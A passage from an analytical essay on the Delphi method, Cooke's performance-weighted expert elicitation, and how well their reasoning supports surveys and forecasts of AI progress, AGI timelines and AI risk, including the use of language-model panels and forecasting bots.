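Sackman, Delphi's harshest critic, also worked for RAND. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), a report for the Air Force, he examined about 150 Delphi studies and related works and concluded that the conventional method was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in principle, and probably in practice too. He charged, among other things, that the questions were vague, that the answers to complex issues were snap judgments, that nobody had a repeatable way to decide who was an expert, and that the supposed consensus was "manipulated group suggestion". He also cited considerable evidence that laymen's results were often indistinguishable from experts'. He recommended that companies and governments stop using Delphi until someone had validated it experimentally.

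Some of this criticism is misplaced. Sackman judged Delphi by professional standards for opinion surveys and asked, for example, whether a panel was a proper sample of a defined population. That matters for finding out what experts in general believe, but a panel of the five best forecasters is better than a representative one for getting the right answer. Sackman also admitted that he had not surveyed most applications of Delphi, and that his verdict on their results was an unproven suggestion.

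Sackman's strongest charge was that Delphi forecasts remain suspect as long as nobody links the questions to outcomes that can be checked independently. Helmer and Rescher should have accepted this charge, because it is close to their own demand for a record. Linstone and Turoff's broad definition of Delphi offers one way to answer Sackman, since a method for organising a discussion can be useful without being accurate. But this answer does not help a government that needs an accurate estimate of how many bombs it faces.

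The recommendation had little effect. RAND itself now publishes guidance on running Delphi panels. The guidance describes group consensus as "a form of evidence" and notes that medicine in particular treats the method as a gold standard for eliciting expert opinion. The doubts persist in medicine too. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* reports that the field has no commonly accepted quality criteria for such studies, and that different groups of experts have given different judgments. The second finding is awkward for anyone who relies on agreement, because two panels can each reach a consensus and still contradict each other.

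### Delphi against other groups

The evidence that Delphi beats the alternatives is better than Sackman's report suggests. In 1967 Dalkey compared questionnaires with face-to-face discussion, using ten graduate students and twenty almanac questions. He had expected discussion to win, because people can exchange more information in person, and he had given the discussions a strict format to keep dominant members in check. The questionnaires did at least as well, and on one measure significantly better. The median of people's private first guesses would have been more accurate than the answer they reached after talking. But the second round of questionnaires was more accurate than the fourth, and Dalkey couldn't tell whether the students were tired or had run out of useful information.

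Two of the psychologists who wrote the review of experts' probabilities discussed earlier, Gene Rowe and George Wright, collected the studies that had accumulated by the end of the century. Their review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), counted how often Delphi groups were more accurate than their rivals:

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Rival better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
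| Statistical groups (people answer alone and researchers combine the answers) | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary interacting groups | 5 | 1 | 2 |

If Delphi were no better than averaging, a split of 12 to 2 or more in its favour would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. For the 5 to 1 split, the figure is about 11%, so the evidence that Delphi beats ordinary meetings is weaker than it looks. Both calculations assume that the studies are independent and that researchers publish failures as readily as successes, which is optimistic. Counting wins also leaves out the size of each gain in accuracy.

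Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures, so the gain may come more from having a sensible structure than from Delphi's particular combination of features. Anonymity is one plausible reason for the gain. *Making better decisions in groups* points out that anonymous respondents needn't fear how others will judge them, don't have to compete for speaking time, and can change their minds once they see a good argument.

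These comparisons also only show that Delphi is better than certain other ways of using the same people. A group can be more accurate than the average of its members' first guesses and still be less accurate than a simple formula. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published with the review, warned that validation studies were few and often left out important details of the conditions.

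### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, built a method around testing the experts, which Delphi does not do. In his classical model, experts answer the real questions along with "seed questions" from their own field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. The better an expert does on the seed questions, the more weight the expert's other answers receive. Cooke and Goossens (2008) argue in *TU Delft expert judgment data base* that expert agreement should not be the goal. The parties agree beforehand on how to combine the answers, and none of them has to believe the result.

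For each quantity, an expert gives three figures: one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible values into four bands with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Suppose there are N seed questions, and that s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true answers that fell in each band. The mismatch between the expert's probabilities and events is

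2N [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)].

The calibration score is roughly the probability that an expert whose figures were right would show a mismatch at least this large by chance. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

For example, two experts might each answer ten seed questions. For the first expert, all ten true answers fall between the expert's lowest and highest figures, five on each side of the middle one, so the mismatch is 2.1 and the score is 0.55. For the second expert, three true answers fall below the lowest figure, three fall above the highest, and two fall in each middle band. Six of the ten are outside the expert's range, when only about one should be, so the mismatch is 15 and the score is 0.0018.

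The model then multiplies calibration by an information score, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower. This penalises a forecaster who is well calibrated only because he never commits himself, like the one who gave a 5% chance of rain every day. But information scores differ much less between experts than calibration scores do. If the second expert's information score were three times the first's, he would still get only about a hundredth of the first expert's weight. The model also drops anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off, which is set to give the combined panel the best score.

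Cooke and Goossens reviewed 45 panels on subjects from nuclear accidents to volcanoes. In 27 of them, the weighted combination scored better than both a simple average of the experts and the best single expert. In 15, it was identical to the best expert because that expert received all the weight. The simple average came first in one panel and the best expert in two.

These results are less impressive than they look. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the review scored the combinations with the same formula and seed questions used to set the weights. Reusing the questions tends to inflate the scores. A fair test would use some questions to set the weights and others to score the combinations.

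Many of the 45 panels also had only about ten seed questions, which is very few. An expert with two surprises out of ten, one on each side, can score 0.83, about 50% higher than the first expert's 0.55, but luck could easily explain the difference. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), Bolger and Rowe calculated that it would take 1,546 judgments to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration.

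One of them, on the risks of Dutch office property, shows what can go wrong. It had five experts and sixteen seed questions about quarterly rents in four cities. The scoring gave all the weight to one expert, a portfolio manager. When Cooke and Goossens removed the seed questions one at a time, eight of the sixteen removals changed the combined forecast by about as much as the experts differed from one another. The middle estimates of the simple average were also slightly closer to the actual rents than the manager's, but the scoring doesn't take that closeness into account. The formula assumes that the sixteen rents are independent, although a slump in one city affects several quarters at once. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction.

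Giving one expert all the weight can make sense if the others are unreliable, just as nobody should average a working barometer with broken ones. But a short test can pick the wrong expert, and then the panel offers no protection against that person's mistakes. A simple average is safer when the experts' track records are short, and the case for unequal weights gets stronger as the records lengthen.

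Even so, the classical model is closest to what Helmer and Rescher asked for in 1959, because it bases each expert's influence on checked answers. It can also show that a whole panel is unreliable. In a study of how radioactive material moves through soil, all four experts had calibration scores close to zero, as did every combination of their answers, though a Delphi study might have brought the same experts to a consensus.

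The model cannot establish that skill on the seed questions carries over to the real ones. Cooke and Goossens acknowledge this, and add that success on almanac questions does not predict success in an expert's own field. That also weakens the RAND experiments that relied on such questions. The seed questions therefore have to resemble the real ones as closely as possible. In 1951 Dalkey and Helmer could have asked their seven experts how much damage particular wartime raids had done to German factories, and compared the answers with the surveys made after the war. The comparison would have given some reason to prefer one estimate to another, though perhaps not a strong one, because atomic bombs differ from ordinary bombs.

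## How far does the argument support surveys of AI experts?

Helmer and Rescher's argument gives little support to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), although the study used RAND's Delphi method and cites Helmer's publications of 1960 and 1967. The organisers wanted to draw up a research agenda for AI forecasting. Of the 32 experts they invited, 15 took part and named the questions and methods that researchers should prioritise. The organisers summarised the answers and sent them back for comment, and 12 of the 15 then scored each item from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. Helmer and Rescher treat a judgment as evidence because events have borne out earlier ones, but no event will show whether a research question deserved a 4 or a 5.

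The large surveys of AI researchers resemble Delphi but are not Delphi studies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Each person answered once, without seeing anyone else's answers, and the paper cites neither Helmer nor Rescher. A RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), still treats this as the latest large survey of its kind, but the survey's figures are out of date after three years of rapid progress.

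The lack of feedback is a small loss, since feedback did little to improve accuracy in RAND's almanac experiment. It matters more whether the respondents meet Helmer and Rescher's 1959 conditions for an expert: relevant background knowledge, consistent probabilities and a record of success.

### Knowledge and consistency

AI researchers know a lot about AI, but it is less clear that they know much about when human-level AI will arrive. Only 7.6% of Grace and colleagues' respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to that question. Neither years in the field nor citations made a significant difference to the forecasts, but respondents with a first degree from Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than everyone else. We would not expect this pattern if the forecasts came mainly from expertise.

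The survey asked two questions about human-level AI, one on when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other on when they would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, the two dates should be close together. Even two single occupations, surgeon and AI researcher, had later forecast dates than "every task".

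Wording may not explain the whole gap, because only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the question about occupations followed several others about particular jobs. In a cleaner test, Grace and colleagues gave a random half of the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for the matching years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. The first half's answers put an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away, and the second half's put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 gives the two forms equal weight, although nobody knows which is more accurate.

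About 200 of some 2,750 respondents failed a more basic test by giving at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, as if AI were more likely to master a task by 2033 than by 2043. Grace and colleagues removed those answers.

The forecasts do at least change in response to news. The forecast date for AI being able to do every task barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, and then became 13 years earlier in the fourteen months that included the release of ChatGPT. Earlier changes sometimes went the other way. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in a paper also called *Forecasting AI Progress*, report a 2019 survey in which one forecast of human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076.

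### What the record shows so far

Sarma and colleagues write that the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration". But a few forecasts have come due, or nearly so, and the most striking concern mathematics.

The 2023 survey included a question about when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". The combined forecast was an even chance within 27 years, or by about 2050 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024 preprint). In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge describes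 guiding the approach, so the proof doesn't strictly fit the survey's wording.

One early arrival does not refute the forecast. If the yearly chance is constant and the cumulative chance reaches 50% after 27 years, the chance of arrival within the first three years is 1 − 0.5^(3/27), or about 7%. Repeated misses in the same direction would be stronger evidence against the forecasts.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, is better designed to reveal such a pattern because it surveys the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 with more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that participants spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with about 16 minutes for Grace and colleagues'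 survey. LEAP also includes 60 "superforecasters", who earned the title through accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Their selection is much closer to what the 1959 argument requires, though their record is in geopolitics.

LEAP asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports a median of 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster of the title, gave 40%. These forecasts cannot be scored yet, because the question requires the Clay Mathematics Institute to accept the solution, which it will not do until at least two years after publication. If the answer is yes, a forecast of 20% will get a Brier score of 0.64 and Mayland's will get 0.36, while a forecast of 50%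 would get 0.25. But a low forecast may have reflected Clay's rules as much as expectations about AI, and Mayland suspected that the question's detailed terms had lowered the others' forecasts.

Forecasts of AI's scores on standard tests have also tended to be too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one edition of the problems soon after the survey closed, though later editions may be harder. The institute also scored the forecasts from its 2022 tournament and found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on such tests.

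In spring 2026, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measuring length by the time a human expert needs. The best system at the time could complete tasks of 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

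Forecasters who always underestimate the pace of progress can still be useful, because readers can correct for a stable error. But the errors don't seem to be stable. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, in a separate survey of predictions for 2025, the combined forecast was about right on AI's test scores, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. No single correction would work for all three.

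The same survey shows a deeper problem with using short-range success to support long-range forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate on the questions for 2025. At most one group can be right about 2030, but their 2025 results give little reason to prefer either.

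### When experts vote on the outcome

In its long-range forecast, LEAP unusually asked whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. LEAP defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all of their non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

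The date of 2050 is easy to misread because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. Assuming the panel does eventually agree, the experts' forecast gives a 50% chance that it will do so by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. For the overall chance to be 50%, this conditional chance must be 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), which it reaches in about 2057. That date is rough, since the 80% and the dates are separate medians that may come from different people.

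A vote gives a vague question a definite answer, so it will at least be possible to score the forecasters. But that answer is itself an expert judgment. Linstone and Turoff accused Helmer and Rescher of taking agreement as the sign of truth, and in this question agreement is what people are forecasting. A panellist could predict the vote correctly even if the panel was wrong about the machines.

### Building AI and forecasting it

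The best argument for surveying AI researchers is that we have no tested alternative for the big questions. Meehl's formulas relied on many similar past cases, and there are no past cases of human-level AI arriving. The explicit models that Grace and colleagues review give median dates ranging from 2052 to later than 3000. On narrower questions, a simple formula may be enough. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 textbook, extended a line through the ratings of chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that one would overtake the human champion in 1997.

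Grace and colleagues call their respondents "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", but think that familiarity with the technology puts them among the people best placed to make educated guesses. That is reasonable, but many people would have said the same about Tetlock's political specialists before he scored their forecasts.

Disagreement among similarly informed experts is a further difficulty for the idea that a personal probability can replace a degree of confirmation that nobody can calculate. The evidence alone is supposed to fix the degree of confirmation, so people with the same evidence should arrive at similar figures. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come and how dangerous it will be. Unwritten knowledge may explain some of this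 disagreement, but colleagues share much of that knowledge too. The rest presumably comes from temperament or prior assumptions, which then also affect the average of the survey answers.

LEAP allows some comparison of expertise in the field with skill at forecasting. On mathematics, software tasks and AGI, the experts' medians were very close to the superforecasters'. One explanation is that inside knowledge adds little, as Tetlock found in politics. Another is that superforecasters learn what they need from the experts. The biggest influence on Mayland's forecast about mathematics was a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland's own contribution was to decide how far to believe him. If this is typical, forecasters need AI researchers for facts and arguments, even if someone else should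 turn those into probabilities.

### Probabilities of harm

Elicited probabilities are now also used to estimate AI's risks, where a record of success is hardest to obtain. The median respondent to the 2023 survey gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be extremely bad, with human extinction as the example. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Humanity's survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters' figure over the experts' by a factor of only 0.9962 / 0.97, or about 1.03, and extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts.

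Wording matters even more with probabilities this small. Grace and colleagues cite a finding from the same project that laypeople's estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly a factor of a million depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw examples of the odds of other rare events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later round of LEAP that still asked about catastrophes that would kill more than 10% of the world's population. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, would allow that some such questions may have no useful numerical answer. In their view, neither a probability distribution nor a plausible range means much when the relevant outcomes or mechanisms are unknown.

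A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) wanted to attach a probability to the conclusion of one such argument, that releasing an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. They proposed a Delphi study in which language models act as the experts and estimate the probability of each basic claim, after which the estimates are combined. For a fragment with seven independent parts, all of which must hold, they found that 95% confidence in the whole requires 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the whole is only about 70%.

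Barrett and colleagues recommend the artificial panel because other people can rerun it and inspect its reasoning. Those are advantages over a developer's private hunch, but the panel could give the same wrong answer every time. Barrett and colleagues illustrate confidence with a weather forecaster who can be 95% confident in a prediction of sunshine because 95% of such predictions have been right. The panel needs a similar record. If its 99.3% judgments were sound, about one in 143 would be wrong, so checking them would take several hundred claims whose truth has been established. Agreement among the models can't replace this record, because models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes. Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most of their RAND report, noticed no systematic bias but stayed alert to "shared blind spots across models".

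### AI systems as experts

Language models have begun to build forecasting records. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that an AI forecaster is usually a general model run by a program that guides it through lengthy research. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026 set by the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025.

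Helmer and Rescher wrote about persons, but their argument extends to programs because it uses the expert as an instrument. An instrument such as a barometer doesn't need beliefs, so the argument applies even if a program has no degrees of belief and therefore no personal probability. Judged by its record, a bot that matches professional forecasters is an expert on the kind of question it has answered, and is better qualified than an AI researcher who has never tracked the accuracy of their own forecasts.

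The bots' success also raises doubts about the importance of unwritten knowledge, which was why Helmer and Rescher thought experts were needed. A language model learns mostly from what people have written down. If it can still match professionals, either the written record contains more than Helmer and Rescher supposed or the professionals weren't using much else. Helmer and Rescher would still be right that nobody can spell out the calculation, since a model's way of weighing the evidence is as hard to write down as a person's.

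Questions that resolve within a few months are more like Tetlock's than like the arrival of AGI, and a bot's success on them carries over to the distant future no better than a person's. A bot's record also becomes outdated sooner than a person's, because developers replace their models every few months. The new model may well be better, but it needs its own test before anyone can assume the old model's results apply to it.
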